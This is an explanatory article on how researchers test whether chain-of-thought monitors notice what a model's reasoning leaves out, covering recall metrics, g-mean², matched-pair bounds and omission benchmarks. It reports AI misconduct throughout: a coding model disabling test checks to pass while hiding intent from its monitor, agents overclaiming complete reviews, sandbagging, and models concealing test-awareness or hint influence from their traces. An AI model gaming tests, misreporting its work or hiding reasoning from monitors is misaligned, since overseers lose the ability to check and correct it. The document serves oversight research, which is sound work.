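# Testing whether AI monitors notice what a model's reasoning leaves out

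## What it means to test a monitor on silence

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers train models to produce one because it improves their results, especially in mathematics and programming. A monitor reads a model's trace, its actions or both, and flags problems. The monitor can be a person, but at scale it is nearly always another model instructed to do this. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early case. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks that required it to make a set of software tests pass. In one trace, the coding model explicitly planned to add a function that would skip every test, and the monitor flagged it.

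OpenAI also trained a version of the model with a penalty for traces that set off the monitor. That version still cheated, though less often, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In one example, the trace discusses possible causes of a bug, and the model then replaces the check inside the test with a line that does nothing. The monitor in that experiment saw only the trace, so it had very little evidence of cheating.

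Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers two ways to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can stop the system whenever it writes a dangerous thought, or can search its traces before release and find no such thoughts. Both arguments treat the absence of a thought from the trace as strong evidence that the system does not have it. Schulz doubts this assumption, because considerations that never appear in a trace can still determine the answer. How reliable the assumption is depends partly on how well the monitor notices omissions, and a test in which all the evidence is visible cannot measure that.

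### Recall, false alarms and an invented example

A monitor's recall, or true positive rate, is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so neither rate means much without the other. Some evaluations, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), combine the two rates into a score called g-mean², on which random guessing gets 0.25. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell some stated property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown. Researchers have to name the property because a trace may show which theorem a model used but not why it preferred one diagnosis to another.

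In an invented example, testers give a model 200 patient files and ask for a prescription for each. In 100 of the files, they have planted a drug interaction that rules out the obvious drug. The model prescribes that drug anyway in 40 of them. Its trace mentions the interaction in 25 of the 40 and omits it in the other 15. A monitor then reads all the cases.

| Files | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
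| Wrong drug, trace mentions the interaction | 25 | 23 | 92% recall |
| Wrong drug, trace silent | 15 | 3 | 20% recall |
| Wrong drug, all cases | 40 | 26 | 65% recall |
| No interaction in the file | 100 | 10 | 10% false alarms |

The pooled recall of 65% doesn't reflect the monitor's recall on either group. It also depends on the model as much as on the monitor. If the model had mentioned the interaction in only 10 of the 40 cases, the same monitor, with the same recall on each group, would have scored about 38%. A developer comparing two models on pooled recall could conclude that the monitor works better on one of them when the only difference is how often each model mentions the interaction.

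Catching three of 15 silent cases, or 20%, is too little evidence to show that this monitor notices omissions. A monitor that flagged silent cases only as often as it flags clean files would catch three or more of the 15 about 18% of the time. A test of silence therefore needs more than 15 silent cases, however large the whole set is.

The table omits the 60 files in which the model avoided the dangerous drug. A monitor should not flag those files either, but it may. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, put misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and found that monitors often flagged responses in which the model had resisted the cue. Their measure of this over-sensitivity was 54.7% for one model, Qwen3-14B. (The measure multiplies the overall flag rate by the overall rate of resistance, so it gives the true share only if monitors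 flag resisted and followed cues at the same rate. Counting each group separately avoids the problem.) They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a model openly relied on an answer it had found in the question's metadata and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. The invented monitor made the same kind of mistake in the two stated cases it missed, where the model disclosed what it relied on and the monitor still did not flag it.

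### Four kinds of silence

An *unstated influence* is a consideration that changed the model's answer but does not appear in its trace. If the model avoided the drug in some of the 60 safe files because of the interaction but never mentioned it, the interaction was an unstated influence. That one would be harmless, but others matter more. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid disease from patient records and found that the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, though the models almost never reasoned from it in their traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in experiments with misleading hints, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer in 11.8% of influenced cases.

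A *skipped consideration* is one that should have changed the answer but did not, and that does not appear in the trace. The 15 silent prescriptions are examples. The standard comes from pharmacology, so we can call them failures without knowing what happened inside the model. The monitor's job also changes, because the trace alone does not show that there was an interaction to mention. The monitor needs the patient file and has to do the check that the model left undone.

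When a model has a *known gap that it does not report*, a monitor with the tool log can catch the omission by comparing the log with the model's final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, models that open files and run commands on their own, to review large sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 213 of those 774 runs (27.5%), the final report neither admitted the gap nor claimed a complete review. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

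"Known" may be too strong a word here, because a log shows which files the agent opened, but not whether it considered what it left out when it wrote its report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a hypothetical agent that reports a failed test suite as passed. If the agent's trace shows that it judged one test to have failed just before it wrote the report, that is evidence of dishonesty. Without such a record, the report is still false, but we can't tell whether the agent was dishonest.

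*Withheld ability* is what a trace omits when a model sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability, usually in an evaluation. Bürger and colleagues point out that the danger lies in the reason for a sandbagging model's wrong answers, not in the answers themselves. A trace that reads like an honest failed attempt gives no sign of that reason, so the tester needs an independent measure of what the model can do. This category can overlap with planted influence. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced sandbagging by adding fictional evaluation pressure to a prompt and requesting a wrong answer, so a silent trace in their data omits both the influence and the ability.

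### What a trace cannot show, and what a matched pair adds

In any one of the 15 silent prescriptions, the model may have failed to detect the interaction, or it may have detected it, treated it as minor at this dose, and written nothing about it. The definition of a skipped consideration covers both cases because they can leave the same trace, and a tester who has only the trace cannot tell them apart.

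Not every silence is a defect. A trace that recorded every influence on an answer would be a transcript of the model's entire computation, so Bürger and colleagues ask only that it state the key factors. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish an unfaithful trace, which misrepresents the reasoning, from an incomplete one, which compresses it. They sampled many traces for questions with a planted hint, kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was in metadata or a visual mark, more samples made little difference. Some silences, then, occur by chance in one sample, and another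 sample would mention the hint. That is a fair defence of the trace as an explanation, but it helps a monitor less, because a monitor ordinarily gets only one trace per answer.

Counting mentions over time runs into the same ambiguity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Spontaneous remarks about being under test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the newer model, but when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. The first result alone would have suggested that the newer model recognised tests less often. Asking afterwards does not settle the matter either, because a model may work out the answer only when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*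 (2026) measures what a model's internal activations encode separately from what it writes, but information can be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

In a matched pair, testers vary the input by running the same case with and without the planted fact, then compare how often each answer comes up. They run each version many times because a model's output varies from run to run. Bürger and colleagues used batches of 1,000 traces per version; the *Beam Model Technical Report* used 30 responses. To extend the invented example, suppose the model prescribes the obvious drug in 40 of the 100 files with the interaction and in 95 once testers remove it. The interaction would clearly be affecting the model's decisions, whether or not the traces mention it.

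The comparison cannot show which individual cases the interaction decided. The model avoids the drug 60 times with the interaction present and 5 times without it. Chance variation aside, the interaction decided at least 55 of the 60 cases. It could have decided all 60, because it may also have decided cases that other evidence would have decided in its absence. Bürger and colleagues show that labeling each file by whether its answer flips between the two versions is unreliable. An answer can flip by luck, so two identical traces could get opposite labels. Removing the randomness from the model's word choice does not help, since one extra sentence in the prompt can change the later text even if the model treats the sentence as irrelevant.

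This uncertainty carries over to the monitor's score, because an outcome that appears alongside a planted fact may not have been caused by it. Fu and colleagues prove that matched runs generally give only upper and lower bounds on a monitor's recall for outcomes the fact did cause. Certifying that a case is clean, meaning that the fact didn't influence the answer, is even harder. If the fact is present and the model gives a different answer, the fact may have pushed the model towards that answer. If the testers use the version without the fact as their clean set, a crude monitor can score well by checking whether the trace repeats the fact.

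A matched pair adds less for skipped considerations. If the answer stays the same when the fact is added, testers can't tell whether the model never noticed the fact or weighed it and set it aside. Knowing that the model didn't respond to the fact is often enough to score a monitor, provided the testers are right that the fact should have mattered.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Testers can make sure of that by planting a fact in the input, as in the patient files. They then need to show that the fact can be found and that it matters. Before any agent ran, Smyth and colleagues registered each planted defect with every file and line needed to identify it. They then checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed the problem, and that every registered file was necessary. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of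 the time when all its evidence had entered their context and 1.8% of the time when it had not. In the other 16.8% of cases where they had all the evidence, they left the defect out. These omissions can include considerations that a model skipped without being told to stay silent.

Deleting a step from a finished text gives testers a known omission and an intact version to compare it with. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) started from reasoning about moral scenarios that a model and two human annotators had checked for errors, then removed critical premises or steps. They made other versions with contradictions or invented details, and annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of the altered texts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and had a panel of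 models verify the result. Only 71 of the 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact held up. In most of the failures, the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally; about a third of the facts in the intact notes appeared in more than one place. The team could not use the clinicians' own notes as an answer key because all 98 that it audited differed materially from the transcripts. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the difficulty is wider, because a reviewer can notice an omission but cannot certify that none remains.

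In the altered moral scenarios, the conclusion came from reasoning that included a step the tester later deleted. A monitor's recall on these texts measures whether it can notice a missing step. Because the tester made the gap, the results don't show when models leave steps out themselves.

The remaining method is to *train a model to leave reasoning out*. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on puzzles, keeping the correct answers but replacing the reasoning with reasoning from a different kind of puzzle. For example, a question about a pattern of ones and zeros came with a worked calendar calculation. When such a model answers correctly, its trace does not show how it reached the answer.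 The researchers trained a second copy on the original reasoning as a control.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each response, which matched pairs cannot provide. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it on edited traces to suppress mentions of tests and the sign in its reasoning while keeping the sign in its answers. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers when a system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, up from 5.0%, which suggests that the sign does track the model's recognition of a test there. In a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, where the model acts with tools, the same prompt raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Either the model did not believe the prompt,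 or it did but still left out the sign, and in both cases the label is of little use in that setting. The training also only partly suppressed mentions of tests. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, 17% of traces still included a remark that the prompt looked like a test question, down from 34.5%.

A model trained to leave something out of its reasoning therefore needs its own checks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends that the model show the behaviour reliably, keep the abilities of the model it came from, and carry no obvious and unrealistic signs of the training in its text or activations. If the training leaves such signs, a monitor could score well by recognising an odd writing style without noticing that any reasoning was missing.

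## The view that current monitorability tests already measure what matters

Researchers first studied what traces leave out by planting hints. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer, then checked whether the traces acknowledged the hint. The hint often changed the answer without appearing in the trace. In early 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models and found the same kind of omission. Both teams were studying faithfulness, or how closely a trace reflects the factors that shaped the answer.

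In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and others at OpenAI proposed monitorability as the standard instead. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), includes deception and biased reasoning among the properties that a monitor may have to predict, along with harmless ones such as whether a model relied on a particular hint. On this view, oversight needs a trace from which the monitor can answer its question correctly, even if the trace leaves some things out, and a good test measures how often the monitor does so.

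### Why prediction and not a complete record

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain the choice with an example from long multiplication. A model that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 may use the fact without writing it down. Its trace is then not a fully faithful record of its computation, but a monitor that also knows this can still follow the working. They conclude that complete faithfulness is a stricter standard than monitoring needs, and they consider it hard or impossible to measure.

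A monitor can miss a case because the trace omits the relevant information or because the trace presents it in a form the monitor can't understand. Both problems lower the monitor's recall, so a defender of these tests can fairly say that they already account for omissions. If a hint changed an answer and the trace gives no sign of it, a monitor that reads only the trace will usually miss the case. The testers need to know that the hint affected the model's answers, but they don't have to decide what a complete trace would have contained.

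In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the two standards can also give different results in practice. They used three methods to train three small open models to reason in fewer words. To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict each trained model's answer to a related case, first without its trace and then with it. A faithful trace should make the prediction easier. The benefit of seeing the trace fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent, which no trace could make up for. One version of Olmo3-7B, for example, no longer gave consistent answers about which patients had diabetes, although it still described glucose as the main risk factor in its traces.

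Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding a cue to the input, such as a user's known preference or a sentence reporting that most colleagues favoured a particular diagnosis. A monitor then judged from the trace whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor mostly retained this ability after the training, so the traces would still be nearly as useful to someone who wants to catch a model deferring to its user, even though they had become worse guides to the model's behaviour in general.

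This result supports measuring prediction, but it comes from cases where the influence takes few words to disclose. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model can admit in one sentence that a user's suggestion swayed it, while a full explanation of a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A short trace that has room for the admission may therefore be too short for the explanation.

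### The three kinds of test

The suite contains 13 evaluations across 24 environments, which are sets of tasks with their own tools and grading. The evaluations fall into three types, which differ in how the testers know the truth about the model's behaviour.

An *intervention* test uses matched pairs that differ by a controlled change, such as a hint. The monitor judges from the trace whether the change influenced the answer. According to OpenAI, this requires the monitor to find out why the behaviour changed, whereas in ordinary sabotage tests it only has to detect that a behaviour occurred.

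Two of the intervention tests use health queries. One of them, about missing evidence, changes a field of evidence in the case. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model), a run counts as positive if the model's final answer resembles the known correct one. The monitor, which also receives the correct answer, judges whether the model made meaningful use of the evidence field. In a few runs, GPT-5.5 considered the correct answer but chose another, and the monitor raised a false alarm because it mistook the considered answer for the final one.

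Despite this test's name, the monitor looks for signs that the model used available evidence, rather than for omissions. If the model ignores the evidence, its answers do not shift, and the scoring excludes the case.

The other health test varies whether the model sees the patient's own opinion about the diagnosis. GPT-5.5's traces often discussed this opinion as a possible trap and did not visibly cite it as evidence, but the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis when it had seen the opinion. The monitor concluded from the traces that the model had not used the opinion, which OpenAI calls reasonable. Recall fell, which OpenAI attributed to the model's traces rather than to the monitor. The test therefore registered an unstated influence without anyone having to specify what the trace should have contained.

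A *process* test uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can only be solved with certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes in advance as ground truth, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. If only one theorem leads to the answer and the model solves the problem, the model presumably used that theorem, whether or not the trace mentions it. The test also has the advantage of measuring harmless behaviour. OpenAI expects models to misbehave less often in tests as their alignment improves, which would leave tests that depend on misbehaviour with fewer cases to score. OpenAI leaves open how well results on harmless tasks predict failures in real use.

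In an *outcome-property* test, the testers change nothing but can reliably measure some property of what the model did. In Impossible Coding Tasks, for instance, a grader determines whether the model cheated to get a passing result, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model intended to cheat. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4o as a monitor of coding tasks, described earlier, worked the same way.

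### How the score works

The suite's score combines a monitor's recall, or true positive rate (TPR), with its true negative rate (TNR), which is one minus the false alarm rate. The geometric mean of the two, or g-mean, is the square root of their product. Squaring it removes the root:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Because the score is the product of the two rates, a monitor that gets 0 on either one scores 0 overall. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, and one that flags nothing has the reverse, so both score 0. A monitor that flags a random fraction *q* of all cases has a TPR of *q* and a TNR of 1 − *q*, so it scores *q*(1 − *q*). This is largest when *q* is one half, which gives the 0.25 usually quoted for guessing.

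The more familiar alternative is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and falsely flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the runs are bad. If 5% are bad, its F1 is 0.43, because most of its flags are then false alarms. Its g-mean² is 0.72 in both cases.

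*Monitoring Monitorability* rejects F1 for this reason. A blog post, *CoT monitorability* (2026), explains that the rate of misbehaviour bears on whether to trust a model, while the monitor's two rates bear on whether anyone can check it. F1 mixes these, so a model that rarely misbehaves and is open about it when it does can score worse than a model that misbehaves often. The post calls the rarely misbehaving, open model the safest one for two independent reasons, and says a measure of monitorability should not penalise it for misbehaving rarely.

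A developer who runs a monitor on live traffic still needs to know how often the model misbehaves. If one run in 1,000 is bad, fewer than one in 100 of the flags from the monitor above will be correct, despite its score of 0.72. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor is practical to use. This isn't an objection to g-mean² as a measure of how informative traces are, since the developer can combine the two rates behind the score with any estimate of how common bad runs are.

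Like pooled recall, the score depends on how often the model mentions what matters. The monitor in the invented prescription example scores about 0.59, but it would score about 0.34 if the model mentioned the interaction in only 10 of the 40 bad cases. This dependence is a defect for someone who wants to know how well the monitor notices omissions. But OpenAI defines monitorability as a property that depends on both the monitor and the model, and by that definition the lower score is correct, because a model that mentions less is harder to monitor.

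### How much of the hint's effect the monitor has to find

Intervention tests need to adjust recall because a model that gives the hinted answer may have reached it independently, and the test should not penalize a monitor for not attributing those answers to the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives an example in which the model chooses the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, so the hint's total effect is 0.60.

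If a model gives the hinted answer in 85 of 100 runs with the hint, and about 25 would be expected without it, then the other 60 are attributable to the hint. Those 60 are about 71% of the 85 hinted answers, so the paper requires the monitor to flag at least that fraction, R, of the hinted answers. The adjusted rate, which the paper calls the minimal-criterion true positive rate, is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. A monitor that flags 51 of the 85 has a raw recall of 60% and an adjusted rate of 85%, because 51 is 85% of 60.

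The paper's g-mean² for an intervention test is this rate multiplied by the geometric mean of two true negative rates. One is measured on runs in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer, and the other on runs without the hint. A monitor that flags every trace in which the hint appears will do badly on the first.

The criterion is only minimal because it counts flags without checking which answers were flagged. Fu and colleagues worked out in October 2026 that a monitor can therefore get a perfect adjusted rate while missing some of the answers the hint caused. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of the 85 hinted answers, just enough for a perfect adjusted rate. The data don't show whether it flagged exactly the 60 that the hint caused, or all 25 that the model would have given anyway and only 35 of the 60 (58%).

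The adjusted rate is therefore an upper bound on what Fu and colleagues call causal recall, the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. If T is the share of all hinted answers that it flags, the bounds are:

(T + R − 1)/R ≤ causal recall ≤ T/R

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Before that trimming, the distance between the bounds equals the rate of hinted answers without the hint divided by the total effect. In the example it is 0.25/0.60, or about 42 percentage points. More runs will not narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing what the model would have done in each individual run. The gap disappears only if the model never gives the target answer without the hint, so testers can shrink it by choosing target answers that the model rarely gives unprompted.

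Researchers at OpenAI published equivalent bounds in the same month, in a note that proposes further metrics to use alongside g-mean². The correction therefore adds to the approach without overturning it. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that its practical effect is moderate. They scored three open models, each with three monitors, using a slightly simplified g-mean² on a scale of 0 to 100. Replacing the upper bound with the lower one reduced the scores by 4 to 9 points.

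They then trained the models to describe in their traces how they had used or rejected the planted information. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of model, monitor and training method on the upper bound, and in 26 on the lower bound. Results on single tasks were less consistent. On one set of logic questions with planted answers, a trained model gained 12 points on the upper bound but lost 6 on the lower bound. A developer can put some trust in a large change averaged over many tasks, but should check both bounds before concluding much from one environment.

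### What the tests found

OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The comparison included its own models and three outside models with full traces, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. More capable monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the trace.

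Monitorability rose when models reasoned for longer. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The two can reach similar results on standard tests, but the smaller one is easier to monitor and uses more computing power when it runs. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax. OpenAI compared a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing power spanning a hundredfold range, but it trained each size only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern.

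But length alone doesn't explain the result. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened their models' traces, monitorability held up except under heavy compression, and the loss tracked how much shorter a trace had become relative to the original model's. A model could write longer traces than another and still be much less monitorable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model on every evaluation in the comparison, yet the two were about equally monitorable.

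OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is evidence against the worry that ordinary training steadily makes models leave more of their reasoning out of the trace, at least at the scale of those two runs.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used g-mean² to follow the same process in two small open models and found that the process depends on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by an average of 0.17 when the tasks required the model to follow detailed instructions, but by only 0.06 when they were science questions. Later training on mathematics slightly reduced the score. The models did not reliably become more monitorable as they got better at the tasks.

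The gains that Xiong and colleagues measured were associated with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not with answers that depended more on the trace. A defender of the approach can accept this, because g-mean² measures only whether the monitor can predict the behaviour. A developer will find it harder to accept if they treat the absence of a dangerous thought from the trace as evidence that the model never had it. Schulz questioned that assumption.

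Some tests went badly. On Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, OpenAI found very low monitorability.

### Flaky Tools

Recall was high on all the outcome-property tests except Flaky Tools, in which the model lacks information or tools it needs and may not say so. Of the tests in the suite, it comes closest to testing silence, because the model can misbehave simply by carrying on with the task.

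Failing to mention a missing tool is harder to monitor than the cheating in Impossible Coding Tasks. To cheat on a coding task, a model has to do something unusual, such as rewriting a check so that it always passes, and it often plans this in its trace, where the monitor can find it. A model can fail to mention a missing tool without any plan. Suppose it receives a question about a chart but not the chart itself. It could reason sensibly about what such charts usually show, settle on a plausible number and report it. Every sentence in the trace might be reasonable, even though the model never wrote that it had no chart.

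To catch this, a monitor needs evidence that something was missing and must then detect that the trace never addresses it. Whether it has that evidence depends on what it receives. In OpenAI's setup for its later system cards, the trace-only monitor receives the inputs and the trace but not the tool outputs. If a search tool returns an error and the model ignores it, that monitor has no independent evidence of the error. The full record would include the error, much as Smyth and colleagues' tool logs showed which files a coding agent had never opened.

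Low recall on Flaky Tools therefore has at least two possible causes. The traces may have given no sign of the fault, in which case the monitor would need different evidence. Or they may have mentioned it in passing without the monitor recognising its importance, which would call for a better monitor. Recall pooled over all the bad cases cannot distinguish between these causes.

Someone who thinks the current tests are sufficient can still count this result in their favour. The suite included a case in which the misbehaviour was an omission, and the same scoring used for the other evaluations exposed the weakness. But this was only one of 13 evaluations, so a developer who looked only at the suite's average could miss the weakness.

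### Public release and use in system cards

Guan and colleagues released most of the suite's datasets in April 2026, together with code for computing g-mean² and a new filter that removes apparent effects that are probably due to chance. They did this partly so that other developers could report the same measurements for their own models. They left out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. Flaky Tools is only partly public. The released portion uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts.

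With the release, OpenAI committed to reporting monitorability results in the system cards of its leading reasoning models for as long as trace monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results to the cards of four earlier models. The new section of the GPT-5 card shows that GPT-5 Thinking has higher trace monitorability than its predecessor, o3. It also shows the same two patterns as before, with monitoring working better when traces were longer and when the monitor had access to the trace.

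Outside researchers have used both the data and the metric. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* used the public datasets and ran into the problem OpenAI had predicted. The model did not misbehave on the outcome-property data, so a monitor had nothing to detect and the paper has no result for that type.

Xiong and colleagues borrowed the scoring but built their own hint tests, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the same scoring to cues that other researchers had developed.

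The strongest evidence that the suite can detect what a model's reasoning leaves out comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's trace monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from shorter traces, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces. The tests did not ask the monitor to look for omissions, but its performance still fell when evidence was missing.

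The gap largely closed in three environments, including the health queries with missing evidence, when OpenAI compared longer traces of matched length. It remained in two others, including the health queries with a patient's opinion. In those queries, the opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but the traces gave what looked like an independent reason for the diagnosis. Longer traces don't help with this kind of omission, because the traces already contain plenty of reasoning and leave out only what shifted the answer.

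But Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra in that test. Across the whole suite, however, a monitor with the full record generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. The more open answers therefore did not make up for the information missing from Astra's traces.

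## The view that omissions need tests of their own

Supporters of separate tests for omissions argue that noticing an omission is a different task from spotting a visible error, so a good score on visible misbehaviour is weak evidence that a monitor can do it. To notice an omission, a monitor must work out what a trace should have contained and then check whether it is there. The monitor that did worse on GPT-6 Astra never had to do this. Supporters can also point to a group of omissions that intervention tests never score as failures.

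### Why a gap is harder to challenge than an error

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* makes the argument about answer keys, test suites and other lists that language models write to define which answers count as correct, but the reasoning applies to anything a reviewer has to check for completeness. The paper calls omissions "witness-poor" because they give the reviewer nothing to point to. A reviewer who suspects a wrong entry can point to it and ask whether it belongs, but has to think of a missing entry before asking the same question.

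Call the full set of candidates V, the set that truly belongs S, and the list under review L. The reviewer can name any candidate and learn for certain whether it belongs to S. But the reviewer can ask fewer questions than there are candidates outside L, and knows nothing else about S, such as its size. Under these conditions:

- The reviewer can expose any wrong entry (in L but not in S) with one question, because the list names it.
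- However the reviewer chooses the questions, there are two possible versions of S that agree on every entry in L, differ outside it, and produce the same answers. The reviewer therefore cannot certify that L is complete.

The proof assumes that the reviewer asks fewer questions than there are unlisted candidates, so at least one candidate goes unnamed. Two versions of S, one with that candidate and one without it, then both fit everything the reviewer has learned.

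Suppose a patient's chest pain has eight possible causes, and a model's trace considers only two of them, a heart attack and acid reflux. A reviewer can ask a perfect expert five questions. The reviewer asks about five of the six omitted causes, all but a blood clot in the lung, and learns that none of the five is relevant to this patient. The expert would have given the same answers whether or not the clot was relevant, so the reviewer cannot certify the trace. A sixth question would settle it here, but in a real case nobody has a complete list of the considerations that might matter.

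A better judge of relevance would not help, because the result already assumes a perfect expert. The reviewer has to think of the right candidate, and language models are worse at producing a set than at judging its members one at a time. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* gave models lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The open model Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.77 when it judged each word separately and 0.48 when it had to list every word that fitted, although it was given all 15 words.

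The argument also predicts that when people revise a text by removing whatever a reviewer objects to, the text gets more accurate but no more complete, because each round takes out some wrong entries and restores none of the missing ones. The paper reports a similar pattern in a company's system for writing school test questions, in which a model reviewed each drafted answer key. Over successive rounds of review, wrong inclusions fell and omissions rose. Among the faulty keys in the final material, a grader counted 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader confirmed just a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions when it saw them again.

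A developer who fixes whatever a monitor flags could get the same result. The visible errors would disappear, the omissions would remain, and the monitor would flag less and less.

### Rules, checklists and short files

The theorem limits what a reviewer can certify, but a reviewer can still notice a gap. A good doctor reviewing the chest pain trace would ask about a clot early, and could well find the gap with that one question. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often monitors think of the right candidate, which only an experiment can show. In the paper's experiments, small models caught planted wrong entries several times as often as planted gaps.

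The theorem also stops applying when the reviewer has the resources to check every candidate. In the invented prescription test, if a patient takes eight medicines, there are eight possible interactions with the new drug. A monitor with an interaction database can look up all eight without first working out what the model omitted.

A compact rule can do the same for a much larger set. When *Judging Is Not Enumerating* asked three Qwen2.5 models to write the word rule as a short program instead of listing the words, their F1 scores rose to between 0.98 and nearly 1. The smallest model had scored 0.26 when listing the words. GPT-5.1's score for listing words also rose, from 0.67 to 0.98, when it could reason first, presumably because writing out its working let it apply the rule to one word after another.

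This matters for monitors, which can usually reason before they answer. But the prompt already gave the rule, and the models only had to restate or apply it. When they had to write tests for a program from a prose description, reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap between writing and judging for Claude Opus 4.8, and it did not help GPT-5.1.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the reviewer has a complete checklist, or just a count. If the reviewer knows that ten causes are relevant and the trace lists nine, something is missing, even if the reviewer can't say what. The paper points out that knowing this isn't enough to complete the list. But a monitor often doesn't need to complete it, because its job is to flag the problem for someone else to investigate.

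So the argument is weak when the omission is an interaction between two listed drugs, but strong when it is a diagnosis that nobody has raised or a new kind of flaw in a research plan. A test set containing only checkable rules would make monitors look better at noticing omissions on open questions than they are.

### AbsenceBench

The case for separate tests would be weaker if models were as good at finding deletions as additions when they could compare two documents directly. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in about the simplest setting possible. They deleted about 10% of a document's lines or numbers, gave a model both versions and asked it to list exactly what was missing. The benchmark has 4,302 such pairs, made from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes), with an average input of about 5,000 tokens. Answers are scored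 by F1, so a model can't succeed by copying out the whole original, which would give perfect recall but many false alarms.

A simple program can solve the task, but none of the 14 models did. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40.0 on pull requests. The small open model Mixtral-8x7B averaged 14.7, although it scored perfectly on texts of similar length in the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to find an out-of-place fact in a long text.

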